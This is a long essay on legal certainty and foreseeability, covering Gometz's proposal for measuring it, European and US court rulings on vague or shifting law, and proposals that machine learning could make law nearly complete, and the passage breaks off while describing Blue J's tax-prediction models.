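# Legal Certainty, Foreseeability and the Limits of Human and Algorithmic Judging

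## What legal certainty is and how it can be measured

Legal certainty is the degree to which people can know in advance the legal consequences of acts and events. The term belongs mainly to continental European legal thought. English-speaking writers usually discuss the idea as part of the rule of law, as Lifante-Vidal explains in *Is legal certainty a formal value?* (2020). People value legal certainty chiefly because it lets them plan. Someone who knows what will follow from signing a lease or closing a business can decide whether to do it. No existing legal system provides full legal certainty. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one could, and whether software that forecasts or makes legal decisions would help.

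The problem commonly arises when someone asks a lawyer whether something she plans to do is lawful. In early 1996, for example, a driver in Montana might have asked how fast she could go on an open highway in daylight. The state had abolished its numerical daytime limit the year before, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* recounts. The statute in force required a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. Her lawyer could have read her that list but could not have given her a numerical limit.

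On a Sunday morning in March, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but also narrow, hilly and without shoulders. Two juries convicted him. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records that, on appeal, the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been lawful at that spot, and he could not say. About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, with no guidelines on the exact point at which speed became an offence. A judge asked about a hypothetical drive in perfect conditions: "So I just don't know?" The Attorney General agreed that a driver would not know, but thought the statute gave a lot of good guidance.

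The court struck down the speed provision, holding that an average motorist would have no idea what speed broke the law. That is a failure of foreseeability, a person's ability, with advice if needed, to anticipate how officials and courts will apply a law to them. The court also objected that the provision left police officers, judges and juries to decide case by case how fast is too fast. This objection concerns discretion, the room that law leaves a decision-maker to choose among several lawful decisions. Discretion can threaten uniformity, which exists when like cases receive like decisions whichever judge or court hears them. The state's highest court ruled by four votes to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). Even with the full record, its judges disagreed about whether the words plainly covered the drive, and a dissenting opinion in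 *State v. Stanko* found it clear that 85 on that road was not reasonable and proper.

"Reasonable and proper" is a standard because it leaves someone to judge the decisive fact in each case. A rule, such as a posted speed limit, fixes that fact in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards. He treats how detailed a law should be as a separate question, since a rule may be simple or very complicated.

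Montana has since restored numerical speed limits. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023) sets limits of 80 miles an hour on interstates outside the larger towns and 70 by day on most other highways, with ten more allowed for overtaking on two-lane roads. A lawyer could now tell Stanko at once that 85 was too fast. But the same section still requires a "reasonable and prudent" speed beneath those limits, so a driver doing 60 on ice faces roughly the same uncertainty Stanko did.

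### Certainty as a fact about forecasters

The Montana story makes it tempting to treat certainty as a quality of well-drafted texts. The Italian legal philosopher Gianmarco Gometz thinks this a mistake. Legal certainty, on the definition that Gometz (2012), in *Indici di certezza del diritto*, works with, is a widespread ability to foresee the range of legal consequences that will in fact follow from acts or events, and the period within which they will follow. The consequences may come from a court's order or from people who simply do what the law expects of them. To call the law certain is therefore to describe some group of forecasters, for instance the residents of a country. Clear wording, stable legislation and consistent judges usually make those forecasters better at their task, but they are causes of certainty and form no part of its definition. (Other writers use the phrase for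 different things, among them the possibility of checking a decision after the event.)

An example from Lifante-Vidal, which she uses for another purpose, supports separating the precision of a legal text from the predictability of its outcome. Suppose an authority grants aid from a fixed total on a strict scale, with no discretion. The amount each applicant receives depends on how many others apply, which no applicant can know. Applicants therefore cannot reliably predict what they will receive, even though the text is precise.

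A norm that officials never enforce can also be an excellent basis for planning, provided everyone knows this. Gometz imagines a scale from 0, for a norm that nobody ever observes or applies, to 100, for one that people always observe and apply. In his view, information about norms at either end is the most useful to a forecaster, and information about norms near 50 is the least useful. If officials enforce a norm in 95 per cent of cases, someone who always expects enforcement will be wrong one time in twenty, as will someone who never expects it when the figure is 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, either guess will be wrong half the time, and the forecaster can do better only by knowing something about which cases will lead to enforcement. If one county always enforces a norm and its neighbour never does, the average may be 50, but anyone who knows which county is which can still plan. In Gometz's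 account, it is occasional and haphazard application that harms predictability.

The second part of Gometz's account concerns what people forecast, which is usually the range of decisions that remain possible in a case. He holds that most attacks on legal certainty succeed only against the unnecessary aim of foreseeing the exact content of each decision. He accepts Hans Kelsen's view that a legal norm is a frame the decision-maker has to fill, and H. L. A. Hart's view that general words have an open texture, which leaves their application to some unforeseen cases unsettled. Sometimes the law itself guarantees more than one possible outcome. Under Article 1492 of the Italian Civil Code, for example, the buyer of defective goods may generally choose between cancelling the sale and paying a lower price, and studying the code will not reveal which the buyer will prefer.

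The range of possible outcomes widens quickly because adjudication, the deciding of a dispute by an authority that applies law to facts, has several stages. A forecaster has to predict what facts the court will find, which may differ from what happened, how it will classify those facts, and what it will order. Two possible findings, two classifications of each and three penalties for each classification already make twelve paths. Gometz calls this a combinatorial explosion. A forecast that covers all the paths will almost always come true, but it may be worthless if the outcomes differ greatly, as when they include a small fine, thirteen years in prison, the loss of all one's property and a tax exemption. A forecast of either a small fine or a slightly larger one is still useful.

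Certainty therefore comes in degrees, and the law is more certain when the range is narrower. Gometz complains that jurists talk as if law were either certain or uncertain. He thinks this leads to fatalism, because people who find perfect certainty impossible then tend to drop the subject. His view has become a common starting point. Ferrer Beltrán, Fernández Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Certainty, the Private Sector, and Empirical Studies*, also describe certainty as a state of affairs that may be stronger in one legal system than in another. They add that the certainty citizens experience as a fact is also an ideal for legislators and judges to bring about.

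### How one might measure it

If legal certainty is a fact about forecasters, researchers should be able to measure it. Gometz proposes sampling a class of people, collecting their forecasts of the legal consequences of given acts, and comparing those forecasts with what later happens. The comparison yields two measures.

What he calls the vertical dimension is the predictive power of a single person, and it has three components.

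- Reliability is the percentage of forecasts that succeed. A forecast succeeds when the actual consequence falls within the range the person named and arrives within the period named.
- Accuracy is how specific the successful forecasts were. Gometz suggests a score of 1 for a forecast that names one outcome, 1/2 for two, 1/3 for three, and so on, after grouping outcomes that make the same practical difference. One could then divide the score by the margin of error in years.
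- Far-sightedness is how far ahead reliable forecasts reach. To test it for pensions, a researcher would ask workers of about forty what they expect to receive and check some thirty years later.

Multiplying the three gives the person's score, which Gometz draws as the volume of a box. The horizontal dimension is how widely this ability is spread through the chosen class, perhaps measured as a sum or weighted average of the individual scores. A society with one brilliant forecaster and many poor ones has little legal certainty on this measure.

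The formula is meant to score forecasts that give a range of outcomes, but it always favours naming only the most likely one. Suppose a case can end in three ways, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and leave timing aside. Naming only the most likely outcome scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Naming the two most likely raises reliability to 0.9 but halves accuracy, for a score of 0.45, and naming all three gives 0.33. In general, the score is the average probability of the outcomes named, so adding a less likely outcome always lowers it. Yet a client who could accept either of the first two outcomes might much prefer the forecast that is right nine times in ten. Gometz offers the fractions only as an illustration and leaves the mathematics open, so a better formula could probably fix this.

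Lifante-Vidal, who admires Gometz's work and borrows from it, raises a deeper objection. She considers the attempt to quantify degrees of predictability doomed because, she argues, predictability means that people could have foreseen a consequence, whether or not anyone did. That alone does not rule out measurement, since solubility is also a matter of what would happen, and chemists measure it by putting things in water. But a low score in Gometz's survey might come from obscure law or from people who never looked it up, and the survey alone cannot distinguish the two.

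Lifante-Vidal also doubts that people always want exact forecasts. In Gometz's pension test, a forecast succeeds only if it matches the treatment the worker later gets. She thinks a worker mostly wants to know the general principles that will apply at retirement, such as whether pensions will still be adequate and whether the later years of contributions will still count for more. Someone could predict those principles correctly, plan sensibly around them, and still fail the test.

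Any measurement of predictability depends on whose forecasts the researcher collects. *Legal Certainty and the Commitments of Predictability (Part I)* (García-Yzaguirre, 2025) argues that predictability is always predictability for somebody. A citizen needs plain public signals, while a practising lawyer can rely on how courts usually decide. Lifante-Vidal uses Karl Llewellyn's distinction between certainty for laymen and certainty for lawyers. Ordinary people rarely know the text of a law, and she thinks they rely mainly on its underlying principles and on how closely it matches the way they already live. A change that makes the law more predictable for one group can make it less predictable for another. The maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse makes life less predictable for a person who did not know a deadline, but more predictable for everyone whose affairs depend on whether that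 person's right has expired.

Much existing measurement uses indicators instead of forecasts. Ferrer Beltrán and colleagues describe a line of research that builds indicators of legal certainty to compare countries, including the transparency of institutions, the clarity of procedures, and the stability and accessibility of norms. In Gometz's terms, most of these are causes of legal certainty. They are easier to observe than forecasts, but a country could score well on them while its inhabitants still made poor forecasts. Ferrer Beltrán and colleagues hope that experiments on how citizens understand legal terms will fill some of this gap.

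### Foreseeable, uniform, correct

Legal certainty, uniformity and correctness do not always occur together, though people who praise legal certainty often have the other two in mind as well. Suppose ten judges privately agree to treat any speed over 83 miles an hour as unreasonable and tell no one. Their decisions are perfectly uniform, but a driver who consults a lawyer in the first week learns nothing useful. As Lifante-Vidal says, a secret rule destroys predictability for those who have no access to it. If the court publishes its decisions, lawyers can eventually work out the threshold from the results. Uniformity helps people forecast decisions, but only if they can see it.

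Suppose one judge always convicts on a given set of facts and another always acquits. Once the driver knows which of them will hear the case, the result is entirely foreseeable, even though the judges' decisions are not uniform. But on the road, before any case exists, the driver cannot rule out either outcome. Montana's Attorney General faced a similar problem when asked whether the lawful speed depended on which of the 190 officers was on duty.

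Predictability is also distinct from correctness, meaning that the law in force actually supports a decision. García-Yzaguirre (2025), in *Legal Certainty and the Commitments of Predictability (Part II)*, describes a city where drivers ignore every stop sign and the police do nothing about it. A pedestrian there can reliably predict that drivers will break the law. Bribery may also be predictable, as may the abuses of a repressive government, a condition he calls "secure injustice". Theorists disagree about whether such cases count as legal certainty. The city has a good deal of it if certainty means foreseeing what will happen, as it does for Gometz, but almost none if it means foreseeing what valid law requires and seeing officials act on it.

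Legal certainty is easier to measure under the factual definition, because a researcher can check a forecast against the actual decision without first settling what the law required. However, a high score does not show that the predicted decisions were correct. When a court abandons a long-settled misreading of a statute, its decision is correct but may surprise everybody, and certainty falls, at least for a time.

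### Four uses of machines

Galli and Sartor (2023) write in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* that supporters of "predictive justice", the usual name for this field in continental Europe, expect it to increase both certainty and uniformity. The name covers tools that do very different things. Galli and Sartor point out that a prediction in machine learning is any inference that adds to the information at hand, whether it concerns the past, present or future.

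Outcome prediction tools usually start from past cases, each paired with the judge's decision, and estimate how a court will decide a new one. They aim to predict what judges are likely to decide, whether or not those decisions are correct. Lawyers already use commercial services such as Predictice and Case Law Analytics to decide whether to sue and how to argue. Such a tool can improve its users' forecasts without changing how any judge decides. If only wealthy firms can afford it, the result resembles Gometz's society with one brilliant forecaster.

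Other systems predict the defendant's behavior. COMPAS, a risk assessment system widely used in the United States, estimates whether a person will reoffend, commit violence or fail to appear in court. A judge may take the score into account, but it doesn't predict the judge's decision, so a defendant who knows his score still has to guess what the judge will decide.

Retrieval systems search for the statutes and earlier cases relevant to a given set of facts. A person still makes both the forecast and the decision, though the systems may influence both by determining what that person reads.

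The last use is to decide the case. Programs that apply hand-written rules have long handled tax and social security matters, where the conditions are well defined and mostly undisputed. Galli and Sartor find that these programs work badly when the facts or concepts are in dispute, as they typically are in court. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read a case file and write a reasoned answer without hand-written rules. Galli and Sartor still consider letting a prediction settle the final decision the most inappropriate use of all. Barberis (2022), in *Giustizia predittiva*, draws the same line between auxiliary predictive justice, which assists the judge, and substitutive predictive justice, which replaces the judge.

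A forecast, a risk score or a list of precedents becomes a decision aid when a judge sees it before deciding and remains free to reject it. An override is a decision against the aid's recommendation. When the aid predicts case outcomes, its forecasts influence the decisions they predict. *Legal Certainty and the Commitments of Predictability (Part III)* (García-Yzaguirre, 2026) gives the example of a judge who follows a well-known model's forecast of other judges' decisions to reduce the risk of reversal on appeal. The forecast comes true partly because it was published. Foreseeability and uniformity may both rise in this way even if the model has no understanding of the law, and counting correct forecasts would not show whether it has any.

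Gometz describes complete certainty as a limiting case in which every forecaster in a society is infallible, exact and far-sighted, and he calls it practically unattainable. Is he right, or could law come close enough that the gap wouldn't matter? Can tools increase certainty, either by helping people foresee what judges do or by changing what judges do?

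## How much foreseeability courts require of the law

Courts have to decide how much legal certainty is enough, because people challenge convictions and injunctions on the ground that nobody could have foreseen them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. It gave the best-known European answer in 1979, in a dispute over a newspaper article.

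The Sunday Times had drafted an article on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. It presented evidence that Distillers, which had sold the drug in Britain, had not taken due care. Families were still suing the company or negotiating with it, and the Attorney-General asked the courts to stop publication as contempt of court, or interference with the administration of justice. The first court granted an injunction, the Court of Appeal lifted it, and the House of Lords restored it in 1973. The Convention allows a state to restrict free expression only if the restriction is "prescribed by law". The newspaper argued that the English law of contempt was too uncertain to meet this requirement.

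Under the Court's judgment, which Refworld reproduces, people must have adequate access to the legal rules that apply to them. The rules must also be precise enough for a person to foresee the consequences of an action, with advice if need be, "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". Absolute certainty is not necessary, since "experience shows this to be unattainable". The Court also warned that certainty can make law too rigid to keep pace with changing circumstances, so many laws are inevitably somewhat vague.

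The Strasbourg judges applied a fairly low standard. Some of the Law Lords had relied on a principle against putting public pressure on a litigant, which the newspaper's lawyers knew about. Others had relied on a principle against prejudging the issues in a pending case, which the newspaper called new. An official committee had found in 1969 that no reported case had punished anyone for commenting on a trial before a judge sitting alone, although some judges had suggested that such comment might be contempt. The Strasbourg judges admitted some doubt about the precision of the second principle. But they cited an 1889 judgment, a standard legal encyclopaedia, and the editor's sworn statement that lawyers had warned him the draft differed from earlier articles because it dealt with liability. They concluded that the newspaper could have foreseen a risk that publication would break the law.

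A risk is much less than a confident forecast, and nobody could have made a confident forecast when the Court of Appeal itself thought publication lawful. In Gometz's terms, the Court required reliability but little accuracy, since the range of outcomes that a well-advised person would have named could be wide. (The newspaper won on another ground, that the injunction was not necessary in a democratic society. The vote was 11 to 9, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 March 1989 vol 149 cc622-3W* (1989).)

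### When judges change the criminal law

A wide range of possible outcomes is harder to accept when they include prison. Article 7 of the Convention forbids states to punish an act that was not an offence when it was committed, or to impose a heavier penalty than applied then. Yet judges develop the criminal law as they interpret it, and they usually apply a new interpretation to the defendant in front of them, who acted before they announced it.

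The facts of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) illustrate the difficulty. On 18 September 1990 a woman told her husband, S.W., that she regarded their marriage as over. He threw her out of the house, and when she returned that evening he raped her. English judges had long accepted that a husband could not commit this crime against his wife, on the theory, published in 1736, that marriage gave him her irrevocable consent. From 1949 they had made exceptions, for instance where a court had ordered the couple to separate or had forbidden the husband to molest his wife, but they had kept the basic immunity. The day before the attack, the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, had completed a paper that described the immunity as generally accepted, called its limits hard to state with certainty, and provisionally proposed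 abolishing it. The Court of Appeal abolished it in another man's case in March 1991. A jury convicted S.W. the following month, and he was sentenced to five years in prison.

The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation. They held that courts may clarify criminal liability from case to case, provided the development is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. The exceptions made since 1949 formed a "perceptible line of case-law development", and the end of the immunity had become reasonably foreseeable. The Court added that rape is so manifestly debasing that the conviction could not conflict with Article 7's purpose of preventing arbitrary punishment.

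The result is easier to defend than the finding about foresight. In the four months after the attack, three English judges ruled on the immunity in other cases. One declared that it no longer existed, and the other two held, with regret, that it survived. These judges had heard full legal argument and still divided two to one against the change, so a solicitor advising S.W. that September could hardly have told him more than that he was running a risk. Mr Justice Rougier, one of the two who upheld the immunity, thought the criminal law should be clear enough that "a man may know where he stands", but conceded that the defendant before him had probably not consulted counsel first.

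The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, had split eleven to six. A dissenting opinion reproduced by Lexploria called the abolition a fundamental change in the offence rather than a clarification. The Court's point about the nature of rape is a moral reason for refusing the man protection. It bears only indirectly on whether he could have foreseen the change, in that judges are more likely to drop a rule that hardly anyone will defend.

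The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Del Río Prada v. Spain* (2013) shows the limit of how much legal uncertainty courts tolerate. Spanish courts had sentenced Inés del Río Prada to more than 3,000 years in prison for terrorist attacks committed between 1982 and 1987. The Criminal Code of 1973 capped the time she could serve at thirty years and gave prisoners one day off for every two days of work. The Code did not make clear whether to subtract those days from the cap or from the individual sentences, but in practice prisons and courts subtracted them from the cap. Del Río Prada had earned 3,282 days, about nine years, and her prison proposed to release her on 2 July 2008.

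In 2006, however, the Spanish Supreme Court had decided in another prisoner's case to subtract the days from each sentence in turn. It gave the example of someone with sentences of thirty, fifteen and ten years. With ten years off the first sentence, he serves twenty. He then starts the second, gets five years off, and serves ten. He has then served thirty years, which is the maximum, so the third sentence is cancelled. For a prisoner with 3,000 years of sentences, work no longer reduced the time spent in prison. Del Río Prada's release date moved to 27 June 2017.

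The Grand Chamber, the Court's seventeen-judge panel for its most important cases, held that she could not have foreseen this, either at her conviction or when a Spanish court fixed the thirty-year cap in 2000. The only relevant precedent that the Supreme Court cited, from 1994, had gone the other way, and no line of cases led towards the reversal. The government argued that the new reading was closer to the wording of the code and therefore foreseeable. The judges rejected this, saying that the "law" on which people may rely includes case law and that the authorities had applied the old method consistently for years. A clever lawyer might have spotted the textual argument in 2000 but could not reasonably have foreseen that it would succeed.

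States may still tighten rules that affect only how a prisoner serves a sentence, such as those on early release. A dissenting opinion, also on Lexploria, relied on earlier rulings that treated the loss of remission as this kind of change. The majority thought the Spanish reversal had changed the penalty itself, because work could no longer shorten the thirty-year term. So judges may complete a change in the case law that was already visible when the defendant acted, but they may not abandon a settled practice and make the penalty heavier without warning.

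Courts can also surprise people by applying an existing offence too broadly. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted many alleged followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *From evidence to assumption* describes how the courts often relied solely on a defendant's use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and in effect treated installing it as an offence. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Strasbourg court held that this approach violated the foreseeability requirement.

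The European Court of Human Rights went further on 5 May 2026 in *Yasak v. Türkiye*, where the Grand Chamber again found a breach of the principle of no punishment without law (*Grand Chamber judgement concerning Türkiye*, 2026). Yeşil (2026), in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, reads the ruling as an extension of the earlier *Yalçınkaya* judgment. The European Criminal Bar Association, which intervened in the case, reports in *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* that the judges stressed the time that had passed between Yasak's conduct and the movement's designation as terrorist. Someone who joins in lawful activities cannot easily foresee that a court will later treat them as evidence of terrorism.

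### When courts contradict each other

In all these cases a defendant or publisher complained of surprise, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011) is mainly about uniformity. On 16 May 2001 a military aircraft carrying troops back from an anti-terrorist operation crashed, killing thirty-four servicemen. Turkish law gave a higher pension to the families of public employees killed by terrorist acts. In fourteen cases, including one concerning the pilot's parents, the ordinary administrative courts accepted that the crash qualified. The Şahins, whose son was the co-pilot, brought the same claim. One chamber of the Ankara Administrative Court decided that it belonged before the Supreme Military Administrative Court, which rejected it because no terrorist act had directly caused the death. The judgment lists the same Ankara chamber among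 those that found for other families.

The Strasbourg judges accepted that the two sets of courts had reached opposite conclusions on identical facts, but held by ten votes to seven that the Şahins had received a fair trial. For conflicts within a single court system, the Court asks whether the differences are profound and long-standing, whether the state has a way to resolve them, and whether it has worked. The Court had earlier found violations in Romania, where appeal or district courts contradicted one another and no one could settle the matter. But Turkey, like many European states, had separate supreme courts with no common superior, and the majority refused to require one. The majority accepted that consistency could take time and that two courts might meanwhile reach different, reasoned answers. The Court would intervene only if a decision was manifestly arbitrary.

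The seven dissenters feared that justice would "degenerate into a lottery" if a litigant's rights depended simply on which court heard the case. The facts support their argument better than the majority's. Turkey did have a tribunal for disputes over jurisdiction, and it had ruled that military pension cases belonged to the military court, but the ordinary courts went on hearing them. The majority's suggestion that the two supreme courts could resolve the conflict themselves did not help the Şahins. In *Giurisdizione per principi e certezza del diritto*, Scoditti (2018) proposes a firmer remedy. He argues that precedent must bind judges when they decide cases by weighing constitutional principles or applying broad clauses such as good faith, even in continental systems that don't usually regard it as binding. That would help within one hierarchy of courts, but two supreme courts could still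 develop rival lines of precedent.

### The European Union and the United States

The Court of Justice of the European Union treats legal certainty as a general principle of EU law. Rules that impose burdens must be clear and precise, and their effects must be foreseeable. The court is especially strict about public access to the rules. In *Heinrich* (2009), security staff at Vienna airport had stopped a passenger with tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the banned articles in an unpublished annex, and the court held that the annex could not bind passengers.

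Under the constitutional void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts strike down a criminal law if it fails to give fair notice or invites arbitrary enforcement. Montana's speed provision failed on both grounds. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a statute that imposed a fifteen-year minimum sentence on certain armed offenders with three earlier violent felonies. One clause counted as violent any crime that posed a serious potential risk of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, regardless of what the defendant had done, and decide whether that version was risky enough. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four cases since 2007. In *Johnson* it treated those failed attempts, and the confusion in the lower courts, as evidence that the clause was hopelessly vague. It added that judges may usually apply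 a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

Disagreement among judges thus helped to invalidate a statute in Washington, whereas the Strasbourg majority in the Şahins' case accepted it as a normal product of interpretation. The remedies also differ, since an American court can strike out a vague provision for everyone, while the Strasbourg court decides whether the state wronged a particular applicant and considers what advice that person could have obtained. Rudy Stanko might well have lost in Strasbourg, because any lawyer could have warned him that driving at 85 on that road was risky.

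### Is reasonable foreseeability usable?

The Strasbourg test is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the judges decide what was "reasonable in the circumstances" after people have acted. One objection is that nobody can predict what the Court will find foreseeable, and the votes in *Yasak* give this some support. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR reverses earlier ruling, finds Turkey violated rights of man* reports that the Grand Chamber voted 11 to 6 to reverse a smaller panel's 2024 finding of no violation. The judges disagreed about what a person could have known beforehand, even though they had the whole file and knew how events had turned out.

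The Court answers that the alternative is worse. General laws cannot list every case, some interpretation is inevitable however clear the drafting, and courts exist partly to clear up the remaining doubts. *Legal Certainty* (Linarelli, 2017) quotes a similar view from the American jurist Karl Llewellyn, who, like Gometz, thought certainty was a matter of degree. Llewellyn saw a scale running from pure chance, through an expert's guess and a business gamble, to what is safe enough to live by, and he wanted "reasonable regularity of decision".

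This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete certainty, but it does not establish the point on Llewellyn's scale at which a state may send someone to prison. The case law protects people fairly firmly against unpublished rules and sudden reversals of settled practice. Where the law is already changing, or courts disagree, it offers little more than a warning to be careful. Even the firmer protection mostly comes after the event. Del Río Prada had spent more than five years in prison beyond her proposed release date when the Court ordered Spain to free her.

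The word "advice" in the test also raises the question of whether a statistical forecast would be enough. In these judgments the Court relied on the materials a lawyer would use: precedents and their reasoning, reference works, official reports and the consistent practice of the authorities. It did not calculate how often each result occurred. In S.W.'s case a count of outcomes would have given him little warning, since the courts had always preserved some form of the immunity. The risk was visible in the reasoning, as judges kept narrowing a rule whose justification they no longer believed. In Del Río Prada's case, however, past outcomes were the better guide, and the Court preferred them to a close reading of the code.

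The Şahins' case shows the difference between the two kinds of forecast most clearly. Anyone who knew which court would hear a family's claim could have predicted the result very accurately, because the ordinary courts accepted these claims and the military court rejected them. The dissenters objected to that pattern, and the majority did not defend it as predictable. A forecasting program could therefore improve the advice that the Court expects people to take. But the Court also requires laws to be accessible and precise enough to guide conduct, so accurate forecasts alone would probably not be enough if a law was secret or gave no guidance.

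## The case that law can become almost completely certain

The European Court of Human Rights has said that experience shows absolute certainty to be unattainable, and it has warned that certainty can make law rigid. That experience came from laws that people drafted, looked up and applied mostly by hand. For more than three centuries, some writers have hoped that a better method would make certainty attainable. A group of law professors, most of them in Toronto, now think that machine learning is that method.

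### Calculable law before computers

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) wanted to settle all questions of "pure law" with geometric certainty. *Calcolabilità del giudizio giuridico e processo penale*, an Italian book on criminal procedure, describes how he imagined two people in a dispute sitting down, taking up their pens and saying to each other, "Let us calculate." Jurists would have had to fix the law's terms in a formal system before they could work on norms as mathematicians work on numbers. The word "pure" limits the ambition, since calculation can show what follows from agreed premises but not whether a witness lied.

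Cesare Beccaria, the Milanese reformer of criminal law, wanted to protect people from the whims of judges. In 1764 he described the judge's whole task as one syllogism. The general law is the major premise, the minor premise states whether the act conforms to it, and the conclusion is freedom or punishment. He warned that a judge who constructs even two syllogisms opens the door to uncertainty. His scheme requires the legislature to have defined every offence in clear, stable words with a single meaning. It works badly with a standard such as Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed, because the syllogism can't begin until someone settles whether driving at 85 conforms to the law, and that is the whole dispute.

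Max Weber, the German sociologist, had an economic reason for wanting predictable courts. A business that calculates the cost of labour and materials also needs to calculate how and when courts will apply the law. Capitalism therefore requires calculable law and an administration that follows formal rules. Weber pictured the judge as a vending machine for judgments. The files and fees go in at the top, and the decision comes out at the bottom with more or less sound reasons. This required formal rules, and officials who could be relied on to follow them, to be in place beforehand. But he asked only that the machine be calculable "on the whole". This demand is much weaker than geometric certainty and more practical, since a business can insure against a few surprises or include them in its prices.

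### From forecasts to commands

The modern programme starts from the description of the law by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who later sat on the US Supreme Court, as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity* recounts how Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar, connected this with machine learning, a technology for making predictions. In 2015 he co-founded Blue J, whose software answers questions of tax and employment law, so he has a commercial as well as an academic interest in the thesis.

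His short paper *The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity* followed in 2016. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) summarise its starting point: existing law is "incomplete". Lawyers answer "it depends" because decision-makers, who may see things differently, settle part of a legal rule's meaning only after people have acted. Past decisions show how courts have filled these gaps, so people can use software that learns the pattern to predict, before they act, what a court will probably do.

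In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett ask why legislatures leave gaps in the law. One reason is that working out the right answer for every situation in advance takes enormous effort, and nobody could read the result. Legislatures therefore choose between a few crude rules and a vague standard. Casey and Niblett argue that technology will make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they call micro-directives, covering all possible scenarios. Each person would receive only the command that fits her situation.

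This is the best answer to the Strasbourg court's worry about rigidity. A speed limit is rigid because the same number applies to every driver in all weather. Alschner (2023), in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers*, mentions limits that vary with traffic and limits that depend on the driver's experience. With such a system, a screen in Rudy Stanko's Camaro could have shown him the limit for that road that morning, and Montana's Attorney General could have told the judges what it was.

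Alarie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine-made rule. A dynamic rule adjusts itself to keep a policy on course, while a micro-directive also varies with the person or company. They imagine a government that wants to halve greenhouse gas emissions in ten years and offers tax credits to companies that cut enough. A dynamic rule would reset the required cut each year, and a micro-directive could also set tougher requirements for companies with a higher market value.

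This example leaves out the difficulty of predicting future requirements. Halving emissions over ten years at an even pace takes a cut of about 6.7 per cent a year. If emissions have fallen by only 10 per cent after five years, the remaining five require about 11 per cent a year. A company can always look up exactly what it must do now, but if it planned a new plant around the first figure, it may lose its credit because other companies were slow. Lifante-Vidal's applicants for aid likewise had an exact scale but could not predict their payments. In Gometz's terms, forecasts about this year become more accurate, while far-sightedness may fall. A legislature could limit the damage by guaranteeing each year's requirement for some time, but the rule would then adapt more slowly.

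### Functional completeness

Alarie developed the programme in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), a book he wrote with Abdi Aidid, a Toronto law professor who had directed research at Blue J. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* defines the legal singularity as a future state in which technology "facilitates the ongoing functional completeness of the law". Alschner quotes the explanation of functional completeness in *The Legal Singularity* as a condition in which "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution".

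According to Alarie and colleagues, law is complete in this sense when it strikes a suitable balance among competing policy goals, it is specific enough for people to apply consistently, and officials administer it with few mistakes. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)* adds a second condition for the singularity, universal legal literacy, meaning that everybody can easily find out their rights and duties. The law would become far more complicated. Beccaria wanted a code that citizens could read, whereas Aidid and Alarie accept a body of law too large for anyone to read, provided that each person can get a clear answer from it.

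Even if the law were "complete", people would still campaign to change it and argue about what is just, and Alarie describes the singularity as a continuing process of improvement. This makes the thesis more defensible than Leibniz's, because an occasional wrong forecast or new kind of case would not refute it, so long as such gaps are rare and someone fills them quickly. It also makes the thesis harder to test, since Aidid and Alarie do not specify how many unanswered questions "practically any" allows.

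### Who benefits from uncertainty

Aidid and Alarie also make a moral argument, which Markou (2026), a critic of the programme, reconstructs fairly in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. Uncertainty lets powerful people exploit unclear law and makes legal advice too expensive for most others, so results depend on wealth as well as on the merits. Alarie and colleagues add that large corporations outbid ordinary people for lawyers' time. Legal advice is also what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge whether she needed it or whether it was any good.

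The argument has force even if lawyers are honest and courts are impartial. A company that takes a hundred doubtful tax positions can treat its losses as a cost of business. Someone with a single dispute over her house cannot average out the risk, and may give up a claim she would have won.

But better forecasts help whoever has them. TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Predicts Worker Classification in the Gig Economy* (2021) reproduces a passage recommending such a model for "better-informed risk-taking and more effective lobbying", which are mainly the concerns of firms. Alarie and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that AI could become an expensive gatekeeper to legal information, and hope that cheap, widespread computing will prevent this. Markou replies that contracts with software vendors and control over data are even less open to ordinary people than litigation is. Aidid and Alarie's argument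 therefore supports free or very cheap forecasts for everyone much more strongly than forecasts that only tax advisers can buy.

### The proof of concept in tax law

The main evidence that this can work comes from Blue J's models of American tax cases. *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code* (Griffin and Alarie, 2022) explains how they are built. The company picks a question that depends on many factors and has no bright-line rule, such as whether a worker is an employee. Lawyers read the past rulings and record the facts and outcome of each as structured data. Data scientists then train a model on some of the cases and test whether it can predict the outcomes of the rest.

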